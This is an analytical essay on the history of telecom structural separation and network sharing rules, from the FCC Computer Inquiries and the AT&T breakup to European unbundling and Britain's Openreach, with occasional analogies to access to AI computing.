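By the mid-1960s, businesses could use a distant computer over a telephone line. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, worried that telephone companies selling such services might give worse lines to competing data companies and make telephone customers pay the costs of the data business. In 1966 the FCC opened the first of three proceedings known as the Computer Inquiries.

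The FCC's first rules, in 1971, regulated communications and left data processing unregulated. When a service combined the two, the FCC would decide case by case which was the main purpose. Telephone companies with more than $1 million in annual revenue could sell data processing only through a separate subsidiary with its own equipment, accounts and managers. This requirement had little effect on AT&T, because the 1956 decree already kept it out of the data processing market.

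The first microprocessors appeared in the same year, and computing soon spread from central machines to terminals on customers' desks, which could both process data and handle communications. In the second inquiry, the FCC proposed three new categories but conceded that every part of the scheme had drawn criticism. In 1980 it settled on two. A basic service carried information from one place to another, and an enhanced service did anything more, such as processing or storing the information. *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (Oxman, 1999) gives the example of voicemail, where the telephone call to the voicemail system is a basic service and the system that stores the message is an enhanced one. AT&T had to sell enhanced services through a separate subsidiary, and any carrier that owned lines had to sell basic service to competitors on the same terms as to its own enhanced business.

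*The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (Cannon, 2003) describes this as a change from classifying machines to classifying services. The new line was clearer, but it could split a single product. Baumol and Willig, economists who also consulted for AT&T, complained that the company had to use a separate computer in a separate building for work that its network computers could have done. James Quello, an FCC commissioner, suspected that the agency had "erected too many structural barriers". The Vanderbilt blueprint would face a similar problem if cloud companies built AI models into their ordinary database and security tools.

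In 1986 the FCC decided that separate subsidiaries were inefficient and held back technology, according to the GAO, the auditing office of Congress. The FCC replaced them with conduct rules. Telephone companies could combine basic and enhanced services if they offered competitors comparable connections to the network and followed accounting rules meant to stop them from shifting costs.

The new rules also caused delays. A regional telephone company needed the FCC to approve a plan for each new enhanced service, and approval took more than 200 days on average. Jamison and Sichter (2008), in *Business Separation in Telecommunications*, cite an estimate by the economist James Prieger that the companies would have introduced 62% more of these services between 1987 and 1997 without the approval process. Jamison and Sichter count this as evidence against separation, but the delays came from the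 conduct rules that replaced it. Conduct rules with faster approval might have done better. The new rules did not end the debate over separation either. A federal appeals court told the FCC to explain more fully why it had dropped separation, and the FCC was still weighing the costs and benefits in 1998.

### The 1984 breakup

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. It accused the company of refusing to connect competing long-distance carriers and other manufacturers' equipment to its local networks, and of buying most of its own equipment from Western Electric. The trial began in 1981. William Baxter, the head of the department's antitrust division, resisted pressure from the Defense Department and others in the Reagan administration to settle on lenient terms. Baxter believed that regulation gave a company motives to monopolize that it would not otherwise have.

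AT&T agreed in January 1982 to a breakup that took effect on January 1, 1984. The local companies became seven independent regional companies, while AT&T kept Long Lines, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The settlement required the regional companies to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks. It also barred them from manufacturing equipment, selling information services, or carrying long-distance calls between the areas into which it divided the country.

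The settlement also benefited AT&T by ending the 1956 ban on entering other businesses, which allowed it to sell computers. Because the breakup combined structural separation with a neutrality rule and let AT&T enter new markets, it is hard to attribute any later change to separation alone.

### Long-distance calls, local bills and equipment

AT&T's share of long-distance carriers' revenue fell from 90% in 1984 to just under half in 1997, according to the FCC (1999). By then, MCI WorldCom and Sprint together had about a third. Equal access let them sell a service as convenient as AT&T's, and the FCC also helped them by keeping AT&T from matching or undercutting its competitors' prices (Shepherd and Graniere, 1990). AT&T still had more than 70% of the market in 1990, and Shepherd expected the decline in its share to slow or even reverse once those limits were gone, but it continued.

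Prices are harder to interpret. Long-distance rates fell 30% in the three years after the breakup, while local bills rose by about $5 a month on average, according to a news report reproduced by the Congressional Research Service (1987). Long-distance carriers paid local companies an access charge for each minute of a call, and these charges made up nearly half of the carriers' costs. But the FCC was moving some of the cost of local lines from these charges to a fixed monthly fee on every telephone line.

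Suppose a carrier charged 40 cents a minute and paid 20 cents of that for access. If the access charge fell to 8 cents and the carrier passed on the whole saving, its price would fall to 28 cents. The carrier would still keep 20 cents, so competition would have contributed nothing to the 30% price cut. To measure the effect of competition, one must first subtract access charges from the price. Competition could also have forced carriers to pass on the savings, but the FCC regulated AT&T's prices and could have required that anyway.

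Customers who made few long-distance calls were worse off after the change. The FCC estimated that customers had to spend at least $4.65 a month on interstate calls for the lower rates to make up for a new $2 monthly fee. The same calls would have cost about $6.64 at the old rates. To offset the full $5 rise in local bills, a customer would have needed to spend about $11.70 a month. A survey by the Consumer Federation of America found that cheaper long-distance calls had not made up for higher local rates for residential customers.

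Later price figures are less reliable. *Trends in telephone service*, a collection of industry statistics, explains that carriers began raising their basic rates in 1992 while offering many more discounts, and that the consumer price index did not fully capture those discounts.

The clearest effect of the breakup was on equipment. The local Bell companies no longer shared an owner with Western Electric, so they had no reason to favor it. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. Over roughly the same period, the number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403. But much of the new business went abroad. The United States had a trade surplus of $1.1 billion in telecommunications equipment in 1978 and a deficit of $2.6 billion ten years later.

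### Innovation after the breakup

Bell Labs invented the transistor and the solar cell, and many people in 1984 feared that the breakup would ruin it. Watzinger and Schnitzer studied patents to find out what happened to research at Bell and elsewhere.

They identified technologies in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974, and compared American inventors' patenting there with their patenting in neighboring fields where Bell had been less active. The two groups followed almost the same trend through the 1970s. From 1982 to 1990, patenting in Bell's fields was 19% higher (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%) than expected from the comparison fields, or about 1,065 extra patents a year. Inventors also worked on a wider range of technologies within Bell's fields.

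Companies other than Bell produced the increase in patents. About 63% of it came from firms that already had patents, which means that much of the gain came from companies that had the skills but had lacked a way into the market. Research spending in the telephone industry also rose from about 4% of sales to 6%, which suggests that companies were doing more research and not just filing more patents on the same work.

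Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated how many patents Bell would have filed without the breakup from the patent counts of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighted to match Bell's record before 1982. The companies that came out of the Bell System filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this estimate, a drop equal to 24% of Bell's earlier average. But they filed about 16 more patents a year that ranked in the top tenth of their field by citations. Bell Labs therefore became less prolific, but its best work does not seem to have suffered by 1990, when the study ends. AT&T spun off most of Bell Labs along with its equipment business six years later.

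The comparison with neighboring fields is fairly convincing evidence that something specific to Bell's fields changed after 1981, but it is less convincing about the cause. The settlement changed ownership and access rules at the same time, and it let AT&T into computing. A new federal court for patent appeals opened in 1982 and may have made patents more attractive, although it served every field. Cheaper microprocessors may also have helped Bell's fields more than their neighbors, but the estimate falls only to 16% when software and data patents are left out.

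Some of the comparison fields are also odd matches. Within digital transmission, the Bell fields included error correction, while the comparison fields included Morse code equipment, which was obsolete, and packet routing, which the internet would soon make important. If inventors moved from a comparison field into a Bell field, the method would also count the move twice, as a loss in the first and a gain in the second.

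Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar increase, of about 15%, after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. They argue that two such increases are unlikely to be a coincidence. The oil result is much weaker evidence. Old patent records often lack the owner's name, so Watzinger and Schnitzer identified oil technologies from patents filed between 1931 and 1940. That method may favor fields in which oil research happened to grow after the breakup.

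Even if the breakup produced the whole 19%, a less costly remedy might have done the same. ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), a summary by the same two economists, warns that breakups can have enormous costs and should be used only when nothing less costly would work. Decades of conduct rules had failed to open Bell's markets, which is some evidence that nothing less costly would have worked there.

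### Back to two large companies

The regional companies started asking for permission to enter the forbidden businesses almost at once. By January 1986 a member of Congress had requested a study of the arguments for letting them in, which GAO published as *Bell Operating Company Entry Into New Lines of Business* (1986). Long-distance carriers lobbied to keep them out because almost 99% of the carriers' calls passed through local companies' networks, and they feared competitors that also owned the lines.

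The Telecommunications Act of 1996 allowed the regional companies to offer long-distance service if they first opened their local networks to competitors, partly by renting them local lines. The FCC also had to find that a company's entry was in the public interest, and to give "substantial weight" to the Attorney General's views, according to a legislative history by Reams and Manz (1997) in *Federal Telecommunications Law*. Local and long-distance companies spent $166 million on lobbying between 1996 and 1998, more than the tobacco, aerospace and gambling industries combined, according to a *Washington Post* analysis that Jamison and Sichter cite.

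The regional companies meanwhile began buying each other. Southwestern Bell, renamed SBC, bought Pacific Telesis in 1997 and Ameritech in 1999. In 2005 it bought AT&T, its former parent, and took its name. It then bought BellSouth in 2006. Bell Atlantic bought NYNEX in 1997 and became Verizon in 2000, when it merged with GTE, another large telephone company. Verizon bought MCI in 2006. Six of the seven regional companies ended up in two firms that sold both local and long-distance service. Qwest, a newer network company, bought the seventh, US West.

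These mergers did not recreate the old Bell System. Neither company owned a dominant equipment manufacturer, and customers could increasingly replace the old local lines with mobile phones or service from cable companies. Jamison and Sichter infer from the spread of mobile phones that local lines may not have been a bottleneck. That may be true of telephone calls by 2008, when they were writing, but it is weak evidence about 1984, when almost nobody had a mobile phone. AT&T and Verizon also owned the two largest mobile networks, so some of the new competition came from companies that already owned local lines.

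### Did separation make the internet possible?

Cannon concludes that the Computer Inquiries contributed to the internet's success, and Oxman, who wrote as a lawyer on the FCC's staff, gives them more credit. Because internet providers sold enhanced services, they were not subject to telephone regulation. The FCC also exempted them from the per-minute access charges that long-distance carriers paid. They could rent ordinary business lines and offer unlimited dial-up access for about $20 a month.

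Blevins (2016) argues in *The FCC and the "Pre-Internet"* that other FCC decisions mattered more. In the 1960s and 1970s the FCC let customers attach their own equipment to the network and allowed new companies to build private lines. In 1976 it removed the remaining limits on resale, so a data company could lease a line from AT&T, add its own computing and sell the combined service to several customers. By the time the FCC wrote the distinction between basic and enhanced services into its rules in 1980, data services were already growing quickly, and hardly anyone had wanted to regulate data processing.

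The timing supports Blevins, at least about the subsidiaries. The FCC stopped requiring them in 1986, and the commercial internet grew rapidly in the 1990s under conduct rules. The duty to sell basic service to competitors on equal terms applied both before and after 1986, so it is a more plausible cause of that growth. The bans on entering whole markets may also have mattered. The 1956 decree kept the country's largest telephone company out of computing for most of three decades, and nobody can know what AT&T would have done to independent data companies if it had been competing with them in 1970.

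Jamison and Sichter argue that the government separated local from long-distance service just as technology was erasing the boundary between them, and that companies then spent years fighting over that boundary instead of building broadband networks. The lobbying and the mergers support their claim that the boundary did harm. They also conclude that conduct rules worked better than separation, but the evidence is mixed. Conduct rules had not opened the equipment market before 1984, whereas equipment purchasing changed within two years of the breakup.

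Their best example of a successful conduct rule is the requirement that regional companies give competitors access to the computer systems they used for orders and repairs. Competitors needed this access to sign up and serve customers over rented lines. But the regional companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because regulators would not let them sell long-distance service until they did. The conduct rule worked partly because a structural ban was still in force, and each company lost that incentive once it was allowed to sell long-distance service.

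## Compulsory sharing of local telephone lines

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the regional Bell companies and most other established local telephone companies (the incumbents) to rent parts of their networks to competitors. The telecom industry calls this unbundling, because a competitor could rent one part of a network without paying for the rest.

The European Union adopted a similar rule in 2000 and kept it after the United States dropped much of its own. The American experience was mainly lawsuits and bankruptcies, and most of the careful measurements of how sharing affects investment come from Europe.

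### Seven parts for rent

Congress gave competitors three ways into the local market. They could build their own networks and connect them to the incumbent's, buy the incumbent's service at a wholesale discount and resell it, or rent parts of the incumbent's network, called "network elements", at prices based on cost. In August 1996 the FCC listed seven elements. The most important was the local loop, the pair of copper wires that runs from a customer's building to the nearest exchange. The others were the switches in the exchanges, the lines between exchanges, the box where the wires enter the building, signaling systems and databases, the computer systems for orders and repairs, and operator and directory services.

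The local loop, the line to each customer, was the most likely bottleneck. A second set of wires to every house in a town costs about as much as the first, but its owner can expect to win only some of the customers. Switches are easier to duplicate because a competitor can serve a whole region with one, yet much of the litigation that followed was about switches.

With access to the switch, a competitor could rent all the necessary elements together, an arrangement known as the platform, and sell local service without owning any equipment. It could offer much the same product by reselling the incumbent's finished service, but the price it paid was then based on the retail price rather than on cost, as it was with the platform. A competitor renting the platform also collected the access charges that long-distance carriers paid. AT&T and MCI used the platform to sell local service to households.

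Congress limited the duty by requiring the FCC to consider, before adding an element to the list, whether doing without it would "impair" a competitor's ability to offer service. The Act did not define "impair", and the companies fought over its meaning for eight years.

### The price of an imaginary network

The FCC based rents on total element long-run incremental cost, or TELRIC. State regulators estimated what an element would cost in a network built today with the most efficient technology available, regardless of what the incumbent had actually spent. They assumed that the incumbent's exchanges would stay where they were and everything else would be new. The rent covered depreciation, a return on capital and a share of common costs.

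The argument for this method is that a company in a competitive market cannot charge for its past mistakes, because a newcomer with better equipment would undercut it. Rents based on historical cost would have made competitors pay for a monopoly's decades of overspending.

The main objection to TELRIC rents is that they fall as equipment gets cheaper, so the owner may not recover what it spent. Suppose a switch costs $1,000 and lasts ten years, and the price of a new one falls by 10% a year. If the regulator sets each year's rent at a tenth of the current price, the owner collects $100 in the first year, $90 in the second and $81 in the third. After ten years it has collected only $651, and counting interest would make the shortfall larger. The owner can recover the full cost only if the rent starts higher, as it would in a market where everyone expected prices to fall. The FCC allowed the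 states to set higher starting rents by adjusting depreciation and the return on capital. TELRIC rents were therefore not necessarily too low, but they depended on guesses about future technology, and each side hired experts to defend its own guesses. A regulator pricing access to AI chips would face the same problem, and it would probably be worse because AI chips lose value faster than telephone switches did.

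### Eight years in court

In *AT&T v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999), the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to choose a pricing method and let competitors rent elements in combination. But it rejected the FCC's list of elements to be shared, because the agency had treated almost any increase in a competitor's costs as impairment, which made the statute's limit on sharing meaningless. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing separately, argued that real competition would likely come from the parts of the business that companies did not share.

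The FCC issued a slightly shorter list and added a duty called line sharing. A competitor could now rent just the high frequencies of a loop and sell DSL broadband over them, while the incumbent kept the low frequencies for voice calls.

In May 2002, the Supreme Court upheld TELRIC in *Verizon v. FCC*. The incumbents had argued that cheap rents would stop everyone from building networks, and the Court answered that competitors had invested about $55 billion in the four years after the Act. That was weak evidence, because those were the years of the telecom boom and many of the investors were bankrupt by the time of the ruling. Eleven days later, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the revised list and the line-sharing rule because the FCC had ignored the cable companies, which had more broadband customers than the telephone companies did.

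The FCC tried again in 2003. It phased out line sharing and largely exempted new fiber lines to homes, but it kept switches on the list for household customers unless a state found that competitors could manage without them. In March 2004 the same appeals court ruled that the FCC could not leave that decision to the states. The federal government did not appeal, and in December 2004 the FCC ended the duty to rent out switches for household service, which ended the platform. Competitors could still rent copper loops.

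In *Verizon v. Trinko* (January 2004), the Supreme Court ruled that breaking the 1996 Act's sharing rules was not in itself an antitrust offense. Curtis Trinko's New York law firm bought local service from AT&T, which rented lines from Verizon. The firm sued Verizon, claiming that it had filled competitors' orders late or not at all to discourage customers from switching. Verizon had already paid $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to competitors over such failures. The Court reasoned that antitrust law rarely requires a company to deal with its rivals, that forced sharing may discourage both sides from investing, and that judges are poorly suited to setting prices and terms.

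*Trinko* matters for AI because no American statute requires a cloud company to rent computing to a competing model developer. A developer that Google or Amazon turned away would have to fit its case into a narrow exception, such as the abrupt end of a profitable arrangement. Otherwise, Congress would have to create a duty to rent to competitors.

### Two collapses

By the FCC's count, competitors served about 33 million local lines at the end of 2004, near their peak and up from about 8 million five years earlier. That was 18.5% of the country's lines. But competitors owned only about a quarter of the lines they served. About 17 million were on the platform, where the competitor supplied little beyond marketing and billing.

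The first collapse among companies that rented lines was over by then. NorthPoint, Rhythms and Covad, which rented loops to sell DSL, all went bankrupt in 2001. McLeodUSA and XO, which served mostly businesses, followed in 2002. The second collapse began in July 2004, when AT&T stopped seeking new household customers, a few weeks after the government decided not to appeal. SBC later bought AT&T and Verizon bought MCI, so incumbents then owned the two largest renters of their lines.

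The incumbents' explanation was that the entrants never had a real business and depended on a price set by regulators. The entrants blamed sabotage, and Verizon's payments are evidence that some of their complaints were true, but the payments don't show how many customers the entrants lost because of the delays. Others blamed the capital markets. Entrants had borrowed heavily in the boom, and lenders stopped refinancing them in 2000 and 2001.

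The crash in the capital markets best explains the first collapse. The sharing rules were still generous when those companies failed, and the same crash bankrupted Global Crossing, whose main business, undersea cables, did not depend on renting local loops. The incumbents' explanation fits the second collapse better, since AT&T retreated as soon as it expected to lose the platform. Few platform renters had switches ready to replace the ones they were renting, perhaps partly because rents were low. Crandall, Ingraham and Singer found that low rents for loops led American entrants to build fewer lines of their own, according to a review of their work in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (Grajek and Röller, 2012).

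### The investor's arithmetic

A rent that covers the full cost of a network can still stop a company from building it. Suppose a network costs 100 and has an even chance of succeeding, in which case it will be worth 180, or disappointing, in which case it will be worth 40. Its expected value is 110, so the company builds it.

Now suppose the law requires the owner of a successful network to share it at cost. Rivals rent capacity and compete until the network is worth only 100 to its owner. If the network fails, nobody wants to rent it, and the owner is left with 40. The expected value falls to 70, so the company does not build it.

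| Rule | Value in success | Value in failure | Expected value | Built at a cost of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to share | 180 | 40 | 110 | Yes |
| Sharing at cost | 100 | 40 | 70 | No |
| Sharing with a premium | 160 | 40 | 100 | Breaks even |

The rivals have a free option, because they can wait to see how the network does and pay only if it succeeds. To break even, the owner must be able to earn 160 if the network succeeds, because the average of 160 and 40 is 100. This premium depends on the risk. If the chance of success were 90%, the owner would need only about 107.

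Supporters of sharing reply that this argument does not apply to the old copper loops. The telephone companies built most of them as monopolies, at rates that regulators set to cover their costs, and customers had no other provider. The risk of failure was small, and because the loops were already built, a lower rent could not stop anyone from building them, so they needed no premium. This is a good reply for the loops themselves. But investors may look at how a government treats old networks to guess how it will treat new ones, which is a reason to write the distinction into the rule. The FCC did roughly that in 2003, when it exempted new fiber but kept the duty to share copper loops.

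The reply is much weaker for AI data centers. Cloud companies built them without captive customers, and they have to keep buying new chips, so a rule confined to existing equipment would soon cover little valuable equipment.

Sharing the risk is another solution. Suppose rivals had to buy half the network at cost before anyone knew how it would do. The owner would receive 50 whatever happened and keep a half worth 90 or 20, for an expected total of 105. It would build, at least if competition from the other half did not much reduce the value of the half it kept. Large AI developers already sign contracts of this kind when they commit to buying computing years ahead, but a small developer may be unable to.

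Regulators can also use two-part pricing, which combines a fixed fee that rewards the investment with a charge per unit. *Regulation and Investment in Telecom Network Infrastructure Facilities*, a research survey by Ben Dkhil (2014), describes a model by Brito, Pereira and Vareda in which this works if the investment is cheap compared with the profit it brings. If the investment is more expensive, the regulator also has to raise the charge per unit, which may price the competitor out of the market.

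Any premium also has to last after the network succeeds. Once it is built, a regulator can please customers by cutting the rent, and the owner cannot withdraw the investment. An investor who expects this will not build, whatever the regulator promises. Economists call this a commitment problem.

### Europe's ladder of investment

European regulators hoped that competitors who rented incumbents' lines would go on to build their own networks. The EU required incumbents to offer local-loop unbundling, in which a competitor installs its own equipment in the exchange and takes over the customer's copper line. Many incumbents also had to offer bitstream access, in which the incumbent runs the broadband connection and the competitor sells it under its own name.

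The economist Martin Cave saw these options as rungs on a "ladder of investment". An entrant starts with resale or bitstream, which requires little money, while it gains customers and learns what they want. The regulator then raises the price of the lower rungs, so the entrant moves up to unbundled loops and finally builds its own network.

A company that makes money on rented lines has more to lose by building its own network. As Ben Dkhil explains, the new network would replace a profitable business, so the company would gain only the difference between the two profits. The regulator therefore has to raise rents at the right moment, despite protests from the companies it has been helping, and those companies have to believe from the start that it will.

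British entrants climbed one rung of the ladder, from bitstream to unbundled loops. Between the end of 2005 and the end of 2009, bitstream's share of British broadband lines fell from 41% to 15%, while the share of unbundled loops rose from 2% to 38% (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2014, *Unbundling the incumbent*). Few entrants in Europe reached the top. *Speeding Up the Internet* (Briglauer, Cambini and Grajek, 2018) concludes from earlier research that the ladder partly worked on the lower rungs but did not produce the competing networks that regulators wanted. The European Commission no longer mentioned the ladder when it reviewed its telecom rules in 2016.

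### Did sharing reduce investment?

A simple comparison of countries with and without strict sharing rules can't measure the effect of sharing. Regulators may impose sharing because the incumbent has built a network worth sharing. Strict rules would then appear alongside high investment even if they discouraged it.

Grajek and Röller tried to separate the two effects. They studied more than 70 telephone companies in 20 EU countries from 1997 to 2006. For each country and year, they recorded how many of five access rules were in force, and they measured infrastructure by the value of each company's physical assets. In a simple comparison, they found no significant effect of the rules on investment.

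They then used only the part of the variation in access rules that they could predict from outside influences, such as the rules in similar EU countries and the governing parties' views on European integration. These influences should affect telephone investment only through regulation. With this method, they estimated that introducing half of the access rules, about what the older EU members did between 1997 and 2002, reduced the incumbent's infrastructure by 47% in the long run and raised the entrants' combined infrastructure by 96%. Because incumbents were much larger, the estimated net result was a loss of about €16.4 billion across the EU, or 23% of the total. Each entrant appeared to invest less, so the entrants' increase came from a larger number of smaller investors.

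The €16.4 billion figure is probably much too high even if the underlying estimates are right. Grajek and Röller measured infrastructure in logarithms and read the changes as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. A fall of 0.47 in the logarithm is a fall of 37%, and a rise of 0.96 is a rise of 161%. With those percentages, the average incumbent loses about €880 million and the entrants in its country gain about €745 million. The net loss across the EU falls to roughly €3.4 billion, or about 5% of the total. The corrected figures still show that incumbents invested less, but they no longer show that the whole industry invested much less.

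The cause is also in some doubt, because the older EU members tightened their access rules in the same years as the telecom boom and crash. The study controls for shocks that affected every country equally, but the crash may have hit the large western companies harder. Deutsche Telekom, the German incumbent, initiated the study and helped to pay for it, as Grajek and Röller (2011) disclosed when they presented it in Vienna. Its involvement is a reason to check the work carefully but not to dismiss it.

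The study's most useful result may be its evidence on the commitment problem. Regulators tended to make access easier when incumbents built more, but not when entrants did. Grajek and Röller also cite a similar pattern that Robert Crandall found in the United States, where access prices in 2002 were lower in places where incumbents had spent more between 1996 and 1999.

In *Capital Structure and Investment in Regulated Network Utilities*, Cambini and Rondi (2012) followed the incumbents of 15 EU countries from 1994 to 2005 and found no significant effect of regulatory intensity on investment. Their index came from the same consultancy as Grajek and Röller's, but it covered telecom regulation in general, including price controls, not just access rules. The two results are compatible, since an effect of access rules could easily disappear in a broader index.

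They also found that incumbents invested more when markets were more open to competitors. Opening a market by one point on an OECD scale from 0 to 6 raised the yearly investment rate in the long run by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 15.7% of the capital stock. The scale combines the legal right to enter a market with the terms for using the incumbent's network, so the increase may have come from ending legal monopolies rather than from requiring incumbents to share their networks.

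Most of the study is about debt, which may have been how the incumbents dealt with the commitment problem. A regulator who cuts a heavily indebted company's earnings risks bankrupting it, so debt can protect a company from such cuts. Cambini and Rondi found that when incumbents' debt rose, one of the two wholesale charges they studied rose afterwards, as did retail prices and investment. An increase of ten percentage points in the debt ratio led to an estimated 6% increase in that wholesale charge. But companies also borrow because they plan to invest, and some of the debt had little to do with regulators. Much of Telecom Italia's, for example, came from two takeovers financed with borrowed money.

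### What British customers got

Nardotto and colleagues studied how sharing affected customers. They had quarterly data on all 5,587 British telephone exchanges from the end of 2005 to the end of 2009, and analyzed about 4,300 in England and Wales. All the exchanges belonged to BT, the incumbent, which by then ran its local network through a separate division called Openreach. Equipping an exchange cost entrants about £100,000, so they started with the largest. By the end of 2009 they had equipped 36% of the exchanges, which served about 85% of the country's lines.

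The researchers compared how quickly broadband spread in exchanges with and without entrants' equipment, allowing for permanent differences between places. At first, an entrant's presence raised the share of lines with broadband by about 2.5 percentage points. This advantage shrank by 0.4 points a quarter and was gone after about a year and a half. In a separate estimate for the end of 2009, broadband was 4.2 points less common where entrants had equipment. Sharing seems to have brought broadband to some people earlier without increasing the number who eventually got it.

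The entrants did improve quality on the lines they took over. In about a million speed tests from 2009, these lines were 19% faster than BT's, after allowing for distance from the exchange and other differences. Bitstream lines, which BT still ran, were 17% slower than BT's own. The gains varied widely. The mobile operator O2 was 66% faster than BT, and the satellite broadcaster Sky about 8%. Controlling the equipment let entrants offer a better product, whereas those reselling BT's connection could compete mainly on price. If the same holds in AI, a developer that can run its own software on rented chips will be able to do more with access than one that can only resell another company's model.

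These results are compatible with the finding that incumbents invested less. Nardotto and colleagues measured subscriptions and speeds, not spending, and they compared places within one country under the same access rules. Even in exchanges without an entrant's equipment, competitors could sell bitstream at a regulated price. The study therefore measures the benefit of one form of sharing over another and does not show what would have happened without sharing. BT's own lines were no faster in places where entrants had moved in, but BT sold the same packages across the country, so a local comparison would miss any change in its national plans.

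### The switch to fiber

Fiber is the strongest test of the investment argument because companies still had to build it, while copper loops were old networks. Briglauer and colleagues studied 27 EU countries from 2004 to 2014, counting the lines that incumbents and cable companies had upgraded with fiber, including lines that used copper or cable for the last stretch. Only some countries required incumbents to share the new fiber lines, and the rent for copper loops also varied.

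A duty to share fiber largely eliminated the incumbents' incentive to build it, as the investor's arithmetic predicts. When the rent for copper was 1% higher, incumbents had an estimated 8.4% to 10.6% more fiber lines. The direction of this effect is more believable than its size, which implies that a 10% higher rent would about double an incumbent's fiber network. Briglauer and colleagues point out that incumbents started with almost no fiber, so a large percentage increase could be a small number of lines.

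In theory, a low copper rent could either discourage or encourage investment in fiber. It keeps ordinary broadband cheap, which limits what customers will pay for something faster. But it also means the incumbent earns little from renting out copper, so it loses little when those customers move to fiber.

Cable companies did not have to share their networks, and the study found that neither rule affected how much they built. At the end of 2014 they owned 43% of the upgraded lines, about the same share as the incumbents. In Britain, having a cable network raised the share of lines with broadband by about two percentage points, and this effect did not fade as that of renting did. A second network thus helped customers more than competitors renting lines on the first one. But regulators could not simply order anyone to build one. The British cable company had dug its trenches in the 1990s, mainly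 to sell television, and never extended them.

Cable also complicates comparisons between Europe and the United States. When the FCC exempted fiber from sharing, cable networks already reached nearly every American home, so most households still had a second supplier. Cable reached only 34% of homes in Poland and 8% in Hungary, according to figures Grajek and Röller cite. The same exemption in those countries would have left many customers with a single network that competitors had no right to use.

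A French study that Briglauer and colleagues cite found that fiber spread further in towns where entrants were renting copper loops. All the towns had the same rules and rent, so the study measured the effect of competitors arriving, while Briglauer and colleagues compared countries to measure the effect of lower rents. Competitors in a town may push the incumbent to upgrade there even if the low rent that attracted them makes upgrading less profitable across the country.

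## Separating telephone networks from retail service

A company that has to rent lines to its rivals still decides how quickly to repair those lines and what to build next. Britain, New Zealand and Australia tried to deal with this by separating the telephone network from the business that sells service to the public. Britain kept both under one owner, New Zealand gave them different owners, and Australia built a new state-owned network and paid the incumbent to move its customers onto it. All three have since been replacing copper lines with fiber, so their records also help show whether a separated network company invests.

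### Britain creates Openreach

In 2004 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began a review of the telecom industry. According to Ofcom, competitors that rented BT's lines faced inferior products, slow development of new ones, poor ordering processes and a general lack of transparency. Ofcom's *Final statements on the Strategic Review of Telecommunications* (2005) concluded that parts of the fixed network were "enduring economic bottlenecks", where effective competition was unlikely for years.

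Ofcom could have referred BT to the Competition Commission, which had the power to order a breakup. To avoid that, BT offered legally binding promises, called undertakings, which Ofcom accepted in September 2005. Under them, BT created Openreach, a division that has run the local lines and the links behind them since January 2006. In this arrangement, known as functional separation, Openreach had its own managers, whose pay depended on the division's results, and only certain BT employees could see its commercial information. But it remained part of BT, under BT's board.

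### The same product through the same systems

The undertakings also required equivalence of inputs, which BT (2014) defined as supplying the same product to every communications company, including BT itself, at the same price, on the same timescales and terms, and through the same systems and processes. "The same" meant "exactly the same", apart from trivial differences, differences Ofcom had approved, and a short list of exceptions such as credit checks and national security. BT also had to give every company the same information about its products, including its plans for new ones.

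When Sky wins a new broadband customer, it enters the order in Openreach's system and takes the next free engineer. BT's retail division has to use the same system and wait in the same queue. If the system loses orders, BT loses customers too, so BT has a reason to fix it. A weaker rule, equivalence of outputs, lets the incumbent keep its own system as long as rivals get comparable results. The regulator then has to decide what counts as comparable, which a shared system makes unnecessary.

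Sharing a system was expensive for BT. It had to move millions of existing customers onto the new products and rebuild its computer systems so that retail staff could not look up rivals' orders. Under the undertakings, BT could either restrict access to a common system or run separate copies of both the software and the data. BT was due to separate the systems by June 30, 2010, but Ofcom later described proposals to give it longer, for instance until it replaced old hardware.

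Like other neutrality rules, equivalence does not stop the owner from overcharging everyone, so Ofcom continued to control wholesale prices. The rule also covers only existing products. Applied to AI, it would require Google's Gemini team to order chips through the same system as Anthropic, at the same price and in the same queue. That would make favoritism in a shortage much easier to detect, but Google would still decide which chips to design and where to build the next data center.

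### The second reform

BT's rivals Sky, Vodafone and Three made much the same complaint about Openreach when Ofcom reviewed the arrangement ten years later, in February 2016. Ofcom credited functional separation and equivalence with supporting competition that had brought more broadband and lower real prices, but the three companies objected that BT's head office still controlled the important decisions about the network. Ofcom's *Delivering a more independent Openreach* (2017) gives an example. BT decided to invest in ultrafast broadband, and chose the technology, before Openreach had consulted its other customers. It chose G.fast, which speeds up the last stretch of copper instead of replacing it. BT made this choice without the other retailers, but it did not break the equivalence rule because they could all buy the result on equal terms.

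MPs on the Culture, Media and Sport Committee were harsher in *Establishing world-class connectivity throughout the UK* (2016), which found that BT was "significantly under investing" in Openreach, perhaps by hundreds of millions of pounds a year, according to Advanced Television. The committee was also surprised that BT required a much higher return on new projects than Ofcom's estimate of Openreach's cost of capital, according to TelecomTV's *UK Parliament scathing of BT's control over Openreach*. For example, if investors want 8% and BT insists on 11%, BT will reject a fiber project that returns 10%, even though the project would make its shareholders richer.

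The MPs blamed this on BT's control, but they may have underrated the commitment problem. BT had reason to fear later cuts in its rents, and an independent Openreach would have had the same fear.

BT (2016) replied that functional separation had delivered strong results for consumers. It also submitted *An economic analysis of Ofcom's concerns and proposals* (Dryden, Nilausen and colleagues, 2016), in which four economists argued that Ofcom had presented no economic evidence for its concerns. BT had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the criticism had some merit. Ofcom mostly described a risk that BT would favor its own retailers when planning new networks, and said much less about how often this had happened.

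In July 2016 BT offered to strengthen Openreach's independence but keep it as a division. Ofcom rejected the offer, partly because BT's chief executive would have remained closely involved in running Openreach and could have seen what its other customers said in confidence. That November, Ofcom's *Strengthening Openreach’s strategic and operational independence* (2016) announced that the regulator would impose legal separation, which makes the network a distinct company under the same owner. BT agreed to this voluntarily in March 2017.

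Most of the new company's directors are independent and must treat all customers equally. The board appoints the chief executive, although BT can veto its choice. About 32,000 employees were to move to the new company, and BT's managers lost access to rivals' confidential plans. BT still owns the network and receives the profits, so it has a motive to favor its own retailers.

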